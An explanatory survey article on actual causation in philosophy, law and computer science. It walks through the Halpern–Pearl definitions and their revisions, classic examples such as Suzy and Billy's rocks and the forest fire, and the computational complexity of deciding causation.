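# Actual causation after Halpern and Pearl: normality, graded causation, causal sufficiency and the search for a final definition

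## Actual causation and the failure of the but-for test

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when the first caused the second, as in "A lightning strike caused the forest fire." "Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim that doesn't refer to any particular smoker. (The literature also calls the particular relation token or singular causation, and the general one type causation.) Philosophers and lawyers have long tried to define the particular relation. Around 2000, computer scientists joined them, using small systems of equations to represent situations. Two of them, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, published the best-known definition based on this method in 2001 and revised it in 2005; Halpern changed it again in 2015. Halpern and Pearl wanted to improve on the but-for test, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without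 the first.

### Why general claims are not enough

Even if smoking causes cancer, and Chris smoked and got cancer, it does not follow that Chris's smoking caused the cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) collects cases in which a particular causal claim is true without a corresponding general one, or a general claim is true without a particular one. Someone reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not in general cause carpet stains. A golfer's ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole, although hitting trees does not in general cause holes-in-one. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, but nobody has ever drunk one, so no particular death has been caused that way.

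Courts need the particular claim because they punish people or award damages for harms that have already happened. On one view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, justice requires that people who culpably cause harm be punished or compensate the victim, so liability depends on whether this defendant caused this harm. Legal economists see liability as a way to discourage future harm, and many of them ask only whether that sort of conduct raises the probability of the harm. Moral blame and explanation after the fact, such as a fire investigator's, depend more on the particular claim than on the general one. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, separate the forward-looking question of whether one variable could affect another from the backward-looking question of whether an event was the cause, given everything known about what happened.

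The but-for test is the usual legal test for the backward-looking question. Hume stated the idea in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory on it in 1973. The test is appealing because people care whether the defendant's act made a difference. It has problems even apart from the famous counterexamples. Suppose a defendant destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman then falls overboard and drowns. Whether he would have lived but for the destruction depends on what we imagine happening instead. Somebody might have thrown him the intact preserver in time, or heavy seas might have wrecked it an hour later. Too many things also pass the test. The oxygen in the air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but few would list it among the causes. Most of the formal work responds to the opposite problem, that some events fail the test although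 nearly everyone calls them causes.

### The forest fire

To show that failure exactly, one needs a way of computing what would have happened. A causal model supplies it. The standard introductory example, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses, has an arsonist, a thunderstorm and a dry forest. Three variables describe them, each with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: L for lightning, MD for the arsonist's dropped match, FF for the forest fire. These are the endogenous variables, the ones for which the model has equations. A further variable U is exogenous, meaning that its value comes from outside the model. U is a pair (i, j), and the first two equations simply copy it: MD = i and L = j. The third equation gives the fire, and it comes in two versions:

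- FF = min(L, MD), the conjunctive model, in which the fire needs both the lightning and the match;
- FF = max(L, MD), the disjunctive model, in which either one is enough.

Formally, a causal model M consists of a set of exogenous variables, a set of endogenous variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and, for each endogenous variable, a function that determines its value from the values of the others. A setting of the exogenous variables is called a context. The example uses the context (1, 1), in which the match drops and the lightning strikes. Halpern restricts the definitions to acyclic models, in which no variable affects itself through a loop. In these models, the context determines a unique value for every variable, which can be found by solving the equations in order.

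The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so the lightning and the match determine the value of the fire, but not the reverse. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving all the other equations unchanged. To prevent the match, one replaces MD = i with MD = 0, leaves the lightning as it was, and recomputes FF. Because the equations run in one direction, intervening on the fire, for example by dousing it, changes neither L nor MD. An intervention need not involve a person; any independent process that overrides a variable's usual causes will do, as Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) explain in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. The tugboat puzzle remains, but it becomes a question about which variables and equations the modeler included, which people can see and debate.

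In a context u where X = x and the effect φ both occur, X = x is a but-for cause of φ if φ fails after an intervention that sets X to some other value x′. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ for some x′ ≠ x.

In the conjunctive model with context (1, 1), the fire occurs because min(1, 1) = 1. Setting L to 0 gives FF = min(0, 1) = 0, and setting MD to 0 instead gives FF = min(1, 0) = 0. Each event is therefore a but-for cause, which is the right answer, since an effect can have more than one but-for cause.

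In the disjunctive model the fire also occurs, since max(1, 1) = 1. But with L set to 0, FF = max(0, 1) = 1, and with MD set to 0, FF = max(1, 0) = 1. By the but-for test, neither event caused the fire, although both happened and either alone was enough to burn down the forest.

This is overdetermination, in which two events each suffice for the effect and both operate. Lewis thought people had no clear judgments about such cases, which made them poor tests of a theory. Courts have to decide them and are less hesitant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law holds two culpable defendants both liable when their separate fires join and burn down a house. It also almost always holds a culpable defendant liable when the other sufficient factor is natural, as with the arsonist and the lightning.

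The problem also arises in real litigation. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many British businesses claimed on policies that covered losses from disease within a set radius. Insurers relied on the but-for test, which favoured them because a national lockdown would have happened without any one town's cases. The insurers lost in the UK Supreme Court in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021). As Insurance Times reported, the judges called the test "sometimes inadequate" and held that policyholders needed to show only one case within the radius.

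### Suzy and Billy

Preemption makes it hard to dismiss the but-for test's failures as confined to odd cases like overdetermination. In preemption, one sufficient process brings about the effect, and a backup that would otherwise have done so does not. The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it; Billy's, equally well aimed, flies through the place where the bottle had been. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. Yet the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test, as Billy's does.

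Lewis handled some cases of this type by defining a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins, the second of whom lowers his gun when he sees the first pull her trigger. The dictator's death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim. But it does depend on her bullet in mid-flight, because by then the second assassin has given up, and the bullet depends on her aim, so her aim counts as a cause. With the rocks there is no such chain. Billy's rock would break the bottle if Suzy's were stopped at any point in its flight, so the shattering depends on no stage of that flight.

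Another reply is that without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered a moment later, which would have been a different shattering. Lewis rejected this reply as a general policy. Someone who eats dinner before drinking poison may die more slowly, and if a later death is a different death, the dinner becomes a cause of death. Halpern and Pearl add a case in which timing doesn't help. Joe cannot drink his chocolate cocktail from the bottle on Tuesday night because it is broken. If Billy's rock had broken it, Joe would have missed the drink at the same time and in the same way, but Suzy's throw is still what caused him to miss it.

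A model of the story with only three variables, ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), has the equation BS = max(ST, BT), which has the same form as the equation for the disjunctive forest fire. The equation is symmetric in ST and BT, so any definition that works from this model alone must give the two throws the same verdict. The model would fit equally well a story in which both rocks hit together, where one would want to call both throws causes. The problem lies in the model, which leaves out the one fact that favors Suzy, that her rock hits first.

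Halpern and Pearl put that fact in with two more variables, SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is intact). The context sets ST = 1 and BT = 1, and the other equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

Here ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or" and ¬ is "not". Solving the equations gives SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1, so the two throwers now differ. The but-for test still fails, because if ST is set to 0, then SH = 0 and BH = 1, and the bottle shatters anyway. But the extra variables record a difference that a better test can use. Halpern and Pearl conclude that for X rather than Y to count as the preempting cause, the model must contain a variable whose value depends on which of them actually caused the outcome. Lawyers argue this way when they show that the bullet entered from the left to prove that the gunman on the left, rather than the one on the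 right, killed the victim.

The ¬SH may seem to write the answer into the model. To address this worry, Halpern and Pearl build a second version with no variable for whose rock hits. At each moment t, the bottle takes a hit if someone's throw is due to arrive and the bottle was not already broken, and it is broken if it was broken before or has just taken a hit. The same two equations apply at every moment and to any thrower. Suzy's rock arrives first, so the bottle is broken before Billy's can hit it, and their definition again counts only Suzy's throw as a cause.

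### Why the method is not circular

Defining causation with a causal model looks suspicious, because the equation for FF already contains causal information. But that information is general. The equation specifies what the fire would do under each setting of the lightning and the match, but not which event caused which. A list of actual causes would need no context to complete it, whereas here the causes depend on the context even if we keep FF = max(L, MD). In context (0, 1), lightning strikes and the arsonist stays at home. The lightning is then a but-for cause of the fire, since max(0, 0) = 0, and the match is not a cause, since nobody dropped it. In context (1, 1), the same equation leaves open which events are causes.

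The definitions are meant to identify which particular events were causes, using facts about what would happen under interventions and facts about what did happen. Halpern and Pearl compare the facts about interventions to what one gets from the equations of physics, and say they do not aim to reduce causation to something noncausal.

Someone who, like Lewis, wants to define causation in wholly noncausal terms will want more. One option, which Halpern and Hitchcock credit to Hall, is to treat the equations as a record of counterfactuals and then explain the counterfactuals without mentioning causes. Pearl instead takes the equations to represent basic mechanisms, and Halpern and Hitchcock lean that way, although their definition does not depend on it. The choice of variables is harder to keep free of causal judgment. Hitchcock has proposed that a model should include enough variables to capture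 the essential structure of the situation. If that means its essential causal structure, as it seems to, then the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that a reductionist would be arguing in a circle. Those who are not reductionists can take this as a reason to argue carefully about which model to use.

### Dependence under a contingency

Nearly all definitions based on causal models repair the but-for test in the same way. They keep the question of whether the effect would vanish without the candidate cause, but allow certain other variables to be held fixed by intervention when answering it. Such a setting of the other variables is called a contingency. Hitchcock (2001) reached a version of this idea that he says "bears a very strong resemblance" to Halpern and Pearl's. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe it as the general strategy of the more sophisticated counterfactual accounts,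 and note that a contingency may be actual, with variables kept at the values they really had, or non-actual, with variables set to values they never had.

The choice between the two decides the hard cases, as one can see by removing each candidate under both sorts of contingency.

| Candidate cause | Contingency | Effect without the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning (disjunctive model) | match frozen at its actual value, MD = 1 | fire |
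| Lightning (disjunctive model) | match removed, MD = 0 | no fire |
| Suzy's throw | Billy's hit frozen at its actual value, BH = 0 | no shattering |
| Suzy's throw | Billy's throw removed, BT = 0 | no shattering |
| Billy's throw | Suzy's hit frozen at its actual value, SH = 1 | shattering |
| Billy's throw | Suzy's throw removed, ST = 0 | no shattering |

Freezing the right variables at their actual values makes the outcome depend on Suzy's throw, while no choice of variables to freeze makes it depend on Billy's. The lightning still does not count as a cause by itself. It does if variables may also take values they did not actually have, but then Billy's throw wrongly counts as a cause too. A definition that counts the lightning and Suzy's throw as causes, but not Billy's, must therefore allow some contingencies that did not occur and forbid others. Halpern and Pearl's informal rule is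 that a contingency must not interfere with the causal process that was actually under way. Their successive definitions are meant to turn that rule into a condition that can be checked against the equations.

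## The three Halpern–Pearl definitions

All three versions of the Halpern–Pearl (HP) definition have three clauses, AC1, AC2 and AC3. They differ only in AC2, which specifies the contingencies one may use when testing whether the effect depends on the candidate cause. All three developed from the "causal beam" definition that Pearl published in 1998. That definition also uses dependence under contingencies, but the choice of contingencies depends on how each variable relates to the variables in its own equation, without regard to the particular cause and effect.

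The definition applies to a model M in a context u. The candidate cause is X = x, where X can be one variable or a list of them. With a list, X = x is a conjunction such as L = 1 ∧ MD = 1. The effect φ can be any combination of events using "and", "or" and "not". X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the effect both actually occur.
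- AC2: φ depends on X = x under some permitted contingency.
- AC3: X is minimal. No proper subset of the events in X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 requires a cause to have no unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the conjunction of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The freedom to choose φ helps with some puzzles. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from catching fire in May's electrical storms, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Bennett thought it absurd to say that the rain caused a forest fire. Halpern and Pearl reply that the rain is a cause of "fire in June" but not of "fire in May or June", because without the rain the forest would have burned in May.

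### The original version and its second test

The 2001 version divides the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and, informally, the variables that carry the causal process from X to the effect. W contains the rest, which one may set by intervention. AC2 holds if there is some such division, some other value x′ for X and some setting w of W that pass two tests:

- AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
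- AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* gives the actual values of the variables in Z′.

AC2(a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w, and the world in which the effect is absent is the witness. AC2(a) alone is too permissive, because it would make Billy's throw a cause under the contingency that Suzy doesn't throw. AC2(b) guards against this by requiring that the effect still occur when X is returned to its actual value and the contingency is kept, even if any of the variables in Z are also restored to their actual values. Halpern describes AC2(b) as a sufficiency condition, but Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, doubts that it expresses sufficiency, since the contingency need not have happened.

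In the five-variable model of the rocks, the equations are SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH and BS = SH ∨ BH, and both children throw. To test Suzy's throw, put BT in W and set it to 0:

1. For AC2(a), set ST = 0 as well. Then SH = 0, BH = 0 and BS = 0, so the bottle survives.
2. For AC2(b), return ST to 1 and keep BT = 0. Then SH = 1 and BS = 1. Restoring SH to 1 or BH to 0 changes nothing, so the bottle shatters in every case.

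Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. To test Billy's throw in the same way, put ST in W and set it to 0:

1. For AC2(a), set BT = 0 as well. Neither rock flies and the bottle survives.
2. For AC2(b), return BT to 1 and keep ST = 0. Now SH = 0, BH = 1 and the bottle shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so one of the restorations to check is BH = 0. With SH = 0 and BH = 0 the bottle is whole, and the test fails.

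No other division of the variables makes Billy's throw a cause. His throw can affect the bottle only through BH, so BH must be free to vary and belongs in Z. BH responds to his throw only when SH = 0. Under any such contingency, whether the bottle shatters depends only on BH, so restoring BH to its actual value of 0 leaves the bottle intact. This calculation formalizes Halpern and Pearl's informal rule that a contingency must not interfere with the process actually under way.

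The forest fire with two sufficient sources is simpler. If MD is in W and is set to 0, there is a fire if and only if there is lightning, so L = 1 is a cause of the fire. By symmetry, MD = 1 is also a cause, although neither is a cause under the but-for test.

AC2(b) is more complicated than a requirement that every variable in Z keep its actual value when the contingency is in place, because that requirement is too strict. Halpern and Pearl show this with a vote in which two people both support a measure that needs only one vote. A machine counts the votes, so M = V₁ + V₂, and the measure passes if M is at least 1. To show that the first vote is a cause, one sets V₂ = 0, and M falls from 2 to 1. If M had to keep its actual value, neither vote would be a cause of the measure's passing, and on the causal beam definition the passing has no cause at all. AC2(b) lets M change so long as the measure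 still passes.

### The prisoner and the 2005 update

Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case in which AC2(b) was too weak. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded or if C loads and fires his own gun, so D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does (A = 1, B = 0, C = 1). C's shot kills the prisoner, and A's loading of a gun that nobody fires does not contribute to the death.

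Under the 2001 version, however, A = 1 is a cause. The contingency puts B and C in W and sets B = 1 and C = 0. With A = 0, D = (0 ∧ 1) ∨ 0 = 0, so AC2(a) holds. With A = 1, D = (1 ∧ 1) ∨ 0 = 1, and no variable lies between A and D whose restoration could undo this, so AC2(b) holds too. A therefore counts as a cause because of the death that would have followed from a shot B never fired.

The updated version of 2005 leaves AC2(a) alone and strengthens AC2(b):

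- Updated AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

The effect must now still occur when any subset of W is set to its contingency values and the other variables in W follow their own equations. In the prisoner case, suppose only C is stopped from shooting. B does nothing, as he actually did, so D = (1 ∧ 0) ∨ 0 = 0. The prisoner lives, so A = 1 is no longer a cause. The verdicts on the rocks and the fire do not change, because each of those contingencies sets a single variable. The only new subset to check is the empty one, which gives the actual world, where the effect occurs.

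A different repair would have kept the 2001 definition and changed the model by adding a variable K for "B fires a loaded gun", with K = A ∧ B and D = K ∨ C. Under the contingency B = 1 and C = 0, the prisoner now lives if K is restored to its actual value of 0, so A = 1 fails the original AC2(b). Halpern devotes a section of his 2016 book, *Actual Causality*, to using the original definition in place of the updated one. The same choice between amending the definition and adding a variable comes up with nearly every counterexample to the HP definitions.

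The updated definition also allows a cause to be a conjunction of events. Under the original definition a cause is always a single event, as Eiter and Lukasiewicz and, independently, Hopkins proved. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl claimed that this still held after the update, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that it does not. He noted, however, that the cause was a single event in every example in the literature up to then.

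### The lamp and the 2015 modification

Brad Weslake devised a counterexample to the updated version as well. Three switches A, B and C each have three positions, −1, 0 and 1, and a lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Here A = 1 and B = C = −1, so the lamp is on. B and C are but-for causes, because moving either to 0 would put all three switches in different positions and turn the lamp off. A matches neither of the others and seems to have played no part.

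Yet under the contingency B = 1 and C = −1, the lamp is on if A = 1, because A matches B, and off if A = 0, so AC2(a) holds. The updated AC2(b) holds too, because undoing the change to B restores the match between B and C, which keeps the lamp on. A = 1 is therefore a cause under both the original and the updated definitions. The problem is again that A and B match only under the contingency, not in the actual situation.

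Halpern responded in 2015 by ruling out invented contingencies altogether. To argue that Suzy and not Billy broke the bottle, he observes, we point to what actually happened: her rock hit and his did not. The modified version therefore lets one freeze variables only at the values they really had:

- Modified AC2: there is a set W of endogenous variables, whose actual values are w*, and a setting x′ of X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ.

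The modified definition needs no counterpart to AC2(b), because when X and W all have their actual values, nothing in the model has changed and the effect still occurs. It also no longer includes Z.

The lamp is no longer a problem. With B and C at −1, it is on whatever A's position, so A = 1 is not a cause. A's loading the gun is also not a cause of the prisoner's death, since with B = 0 and C = 1 he dies whatever A does.

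In the rock-throwing example, the modified definition only allows contingencies that freeze variables at their actual values. With BH frozen at 0, stopping Suzy's throw gives BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the shattering doesn't depend on it whichever variables are frozen. This argument is much shorter than searching through divisions of the variables into Z and W.

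Halpern had earlier defended the updated version against the lamp example by asking for a better model, and his argument shows what the equation alone leaves out. The lamp might instead be wired to light when some position is empty. With three switches and three positions, that happens exactly when two switches share a position, so the equation for the lamp is the same. But A now seems to matter, since position 0 is empty partly because A is not there. Suppose each position has a variable that is 1 when the position is empty, and the lamp lights if any of these is 1. Only position 0 is actually empty. Moving A to 0 while holding the other two variables at 0 turns the lamp off, so A = 1 is a cause under the modified version. If the variables instead record whether two switches match at each position, A = 1 is not a cause under any version. Without such variables, the modified version gives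 the verdict that suits the matching story, so someone with the empty-position story in mind must add variables to get the right one.

All three versions count but-for causes as causes, since W can always be left empty. On all three, causation is also not transitive, whereas Lewis's account makes it transitive by defining causes through chains of dependence. Suppose a doctor treats Billy for a non-fatal illness on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not treat him. Two doses would kill him, so he is alive on Wednesday because Tuesday's doctor did not treat him. Both links are but-for causes. But Monday's treatment is not a cause of his being alive, because death requires both doses, so withholding Monday's dose could not kill him under any contingency.

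### Joint causes and their parts

In the forest fire with two sufficient sources, the modified definition departs from the others in a way that many readers will find odd. When testing the lightning, we may hold the match fixed only at its actual value, MD = 1, and the fire then burns with or without lightning. So L = 1 is not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is MD = 1. Setting both to 0 prevents the fire, and AC3 is satisfied because neither change prevents it alone. The conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 is therefore a cause of the fire, and the only one involving the lightning or the match.

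Halpern calls each event in such a conjunction part of a cause. He grants that the older versions arguably have an advantage here, since under them the lightning and the match are each causes in their own right. But the older versions give the same verdict whether the fire needs both sources or only one, whereas the modified version yields two separate causes when the fire needs both and one joint cause when either would be enough.

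Halpern also observed in 2015 that what we call causes in everyday speech often correspond to parts of causes under the modified definition. Beckers reports that Halpern's 2016 book goes further and suggests treating "part of a cause" as synonymous with "cause". On that reading the lightning is a cause, but the verdicts look less distinctive. The precaution also becomes a cause again in bogus prevention, where someone takes precautions against a threat that never comes.

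Whether an event is a whole cause or part of one can also depend on how much detail the model contains. Suppose we replace the single equation for the fire with three variables, "lightning only", "match only" and "both". The fire burns if any of them is 1, and in fact only "both" is. If we hold "lightning only" and "match only" at 0 and remove the lightning, "both" becomes 0 and there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. The match is too, by the same argument. Halpern regards this as a virtue, because someone who includes these variables cares about how the fire came about. Without the lightning there would still have been a fire, but it would have started by a different route.

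The same device can also favour one cause over the other. Suppose the only extra variable is "match only", and the fire burns if there is lightning or if "match only" is 1. Then the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one, because the equations now have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy. Halpern accepts this too, because he thinks a modeller who adds only that variable is interested only in whether the fire was due to lightning. A critic could fairly object that two people who agree on the facts about a fire can then reach opposite verdicts on the arsonist.

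Halpern proves that if X = x is part of a cause under the modified definition, then it is a cause under both the original and the updated definitions. The proof moves the rest of the joint cause into the contingency. Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ together form a modified cause, with some other variables frozen at their actual values. The contingency for X₁ alone keeps those variables frozen and sets X₂ and X₃ to their alternative values. Changing X₁ now removes the effect, so AC2(a) holds. AC2(b) requires the effect to hold when X₁ is returned to its actual value. If it did not, changing X₂ and X₃ with X₁ frozen would be enough to remove the effect, and the joint cause would violate the minimality condition AC3. A similar argument covers the cases in which AC2(b), in its original or updated form, also restores other variables to their actual values.

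In the forest fire, this means setting the match to 0 in the contingency when testing whether the lightning is a cause, as the original definition did. The converse of the theorem is false, because the switch A in the simple lamp model is a cause under the older versions but not even part of one under the modified version.

### A polluted river and an election

Joint causes have some practical importance in legal disputes. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. He asks which company caused the deaths for different values of k, the number of kilograms that is enough to kill the fish.

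| Lethal amount | Original and updated versions | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| k = 120 kg | A and B are each causes | A and B are each causes |
| k = 80 kg | A is a cause; B is too, if A could have dumped an intermediate amount | only A is a cause |
| k = 50 kg | A and B are each causes | A and B are a joint cause |

If the threshold is 120 kilograms, neither company's waste would have been enough alone, so each is a but-for cause. If it is 50 kilograms, either company's waste would have been enough alone, as in the forest fire.

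If it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish, only A dumped enough to do so alone. Under the modified version, only A is a cause, because the fish die whatever B does when A is held at 100. Under the older versions, whether B is a cause depends on what A might have dumped. If A's only options were 0 and 100, B is not a cause, because the fish survive B's 60 kilograms when A dumps nothing and die regardless of B when A dumps 100. B is a cause if A could also have dumped some amount from 20 up to just under 80. With A at 50, for example, the fish die if B dumps 60 and survive if B dumps nothing.

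Halpern notes that the law typically wants to count B as a contributing cause, and wonders whether this should depend on the amounts that A could have dumped. It is hard to see why it should, when everyone knows that A in fact dumped 100. The modified version avoids that dependence but does not count B as a cause at all, and Halpern suggests assessing B's share with a measure of blame that accounts for what B knew about A's dumping.

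The philosopher Jonathan Livengood found a similar sensitivity in elections. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated definitions, each vote for A is a cause of A's victory, because if seven of A's other supporters had voted for B, A would have won only 10–9, and changing that vote too would have given B the victory. The two votes for B are not causes, since changing either of them could only have helped A.

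Suppose we add a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes, so that the result is 17–2–0. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, the count would have been 9–2–8. If one of B's supporters had then also voted for C, A and C would have tied at nine. If that voter stays with B, A wins by one, and returning any of the eight to A only increases the lead. The updated AC2(b) therefore holds, and both votes for B are causes of A's victory, because a vote for B is a vote withheld from C. But C received no votes, and it is strange that adding C to the ballot should make votes against A causes of A's victory.

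Under the modified version, the votes for B are neither causes nor parts of causes, with or without C. The causes are groups of A's supporters just large enough to have changed the result. Halpern gives the size of such a group as ten, but eight is enough, because eight switches from A to B give 9–10, while seven leave A ahead by 10–9. By AC3, the causes are therefore the groups of exactly eight. There are 24,310 of them, and each of A's 17 supporters belongs to many, so each vote is part of a cause. People don't normally list the causes of an election this way, so it is natural here to follow Halpern's suggestion and call the individual votes causes.

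Not every voting case favours the modified version. Clark Glymour and colleagues describe a ranch where five people vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first person dissents, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote against, so the round-up goes ahead. The first person's vote is a but-for cause, because changing it would leave a 4–1 majority for staying. The second person's vote is not, because if it changed, the first person would be the lone dissenter and the round-up would still go ahead.

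Under the older versions, all five votes are causes, including the three against. Under the modified version, only the first person's vote is a cause. Halpern's own intuition is that the first two votes are both causes. All three definitions give that result, but only after he adds variables to the model that record which of the three rules was in force.

### How hard the definitions are to apply

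The modified version is also easier to compute with. Computer scientists classify problems by how their difficulty grows with size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any in NP, and no known method solves every case of such a problem quickly.

Under the modified definition, a proof that X = x satisfies AC2 consists of the variables to freeze and the alternative value of X, and it can be checked by solving the equations once. Checking AC3 is in co-NP, because a smaller set of events that also satisfies AC2 would disprove minimality. Halpern proves that deciding whether a conjunction is a cause is complete for D₁ᴾ, the class of problems where the answer is "yes" exactly when an NP condition and a co-NP condition both hold. If the candidate is a single event,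 AC3 holds trivially, and the problem is NP-complete.

One half of his proof shows where the difficulty lies. It starts from the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables X₁ to Xₙ makes a logical formula F true. The proof builds a model in which X₀ = 0 in the actual context, X₁ to Xₙ all copy X₀, and Y = X₀ ∧ F. Setting X₀ to 1 turns every copy to 1 as well, except those frozen at 0. Choosing which variables to freeze is therefore the same as choosing which to make false, and X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly if some choice makes F true. So a fast general method for finding causes could also solve every problem in NP quickly.

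Deciding causation is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy under the two older definitions than under the modified one. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete under the original definition, and Aleksandrowicz and colleagues showed in a 2014 paper that it is D₂ᴾ-complete under the updated one. The extra difficulty comes from AC2(b), which requires checking that the effect survives every restoration, even when the contingency is given. With thirty variables besides the candidate cause, the updated AC2(b) covers more than a billion combinations of subsets, whereas checking a proposed witness under the modified definition takes a single pass through the equations.

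Computational complexity doesn't matter for the examples in this literature, which have five or six variables and can be checked by hand or with a short program. It matters for large models, such as a model of a computer system that an engineer uses to find the cause of a failure. Under the modified definition, finding a witness can still take impractically long in the worst case. But for single events the search is of the same kind as the satisfiability problem, for which computer scientists have built highly efficient solvers, and anyone can quickly verify a witness once it is found.

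### Beyond causal models

The simplicity of the modified version also makes it possible to detach it from causal models. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, boil it down to the idea that A is a cause of B if, given some further truth C, A is a but-for cause of B. They restate the three clauses for any kind of model in which one can evaluate counterfactuals:

- AC1′: A and B are both true.
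- AC2′: there is a permitted statement C that is true, and if A were false and C still true, B would be false.
- AC3′: no permitted statement that is weaker than A also satisfies AC2′.

In a causal model, C corresponds to the frozen variables. For Suzy's throw, C is "Billy's rock did not hit the bottle". The user chooses the set of permitted statements. If it consists of conjunctions of events such as BH = 0, Halpern and Pass prove that the clauses give exactly the verdicts of the modified HP definition in causal models. They prove a similar equivalence for Lewis-style models, in which a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest possible worlds where its antecedent does. There the permitted set must also include statements of the form "X has either its actual value or this particular other value". An HP cause needs only one alternative value that removes the effect, and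 these statements can specify that value.

Halpern and Pass widen what can count as a cause or an effect. The HP definition requires a cause to be a conjunction of events, which Halpern and Pearl defended in 2005 by arguing that once all the facts are known, "A or B caused it" can only mean that A did or that B did. Halpern and Pass also allow disjunctions, beliefs and counterfactuals within counterfactuals, so one can ask, for example, whether Alice's belief that a vaccine works caused her to take it. In the fire with two sufficient sources, "lightning or match" passes AC2′ with nothing held fixed, because there would have been no fire if neither had occurred.

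They can also accommodate backtracking, the kind of counterfactual reasoning in which a change to one event leads us to imagine different earlier events. Interventions exclude it because they leave everything upstream unchanged. Suppose that Billy only ever throws when Suzy does, and that in the closest world where he doesn't throw, she doesn't either. In that world the bottle survives, so his throw counts as a cause of the shattering. Adding to C the statement that the context is the actual one rules out backtracking, and Billy's throw is then no longer a cause. It is doubtful whether counting his throw as a cause is ever right, but the framework makes the choice explicit.

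If the permitted set contains arbitrary disjunctions, however, any true statement becomes a cause of any other. For example, if it rained in Peru on the day the bottle shattered, then "it rained in Peru or the bottle is whole" is true. Had it not rained while that statement remained true, the bottle would have been whole, so the rain counts as a cause of the shattering. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, who also defined causation as dependence with something held fixed, had met the same problem and required that whatever is held fixed be suitably "natural". Halpern and Pearl objected that judging what is natural was largely subjective. Their own definition allows contingencies only to assign values to variables. Even a modest relaxation of this rule can give a wrong result. If one may hold fixed "Suzy's rock missed or Billy's did", which is true because Billy's did, then Billy's throw becomes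 a cause of the shattering in the causal model.

Restricting the set too far can also give verdicts that seem wrong. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and it explodes. Under the HP definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because he could have prevented it by entering the right code. If one works with closest worlds and permits only conjunctions of events, the answer depends on what he would have entered had he stayed, so his running away is a cause if he knew the code and not otherwise. That seems better, but if the code has a single digit and Bob could have tried all ten, the HP verdict seems right even if he did not know the code. Halpern and Pass suggest that the difference lies in how normal the imagined alternative is, and say that they are exploring ways to build this into the permitted set.

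## Cases with the same equations and different verdicts

The bomb and its code suggest that the equations of a causal model may not settle what caused what. A more general argument for the same conclusion uses pairs of stories. Two models are isomorphic if their equations and actual values match under some relabeling of the variables. The argument has two premises:

1. A definition that uses only a model's equations and actual values must give corresponding verdicts on isomorphic models.
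2. Some pairs of situations have isomorphic models, yet people give opposite verdicts on them.

Because people give different verdicts in some cases with the same equations, a definition of causation must use more than the equations to agree with them in every case. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Whether an event is a cause under the HP definition depends on what the equations yield when one sets some variables and holds others fixed, not on the variables' names. The same is true of any rival definition that uses the same information.

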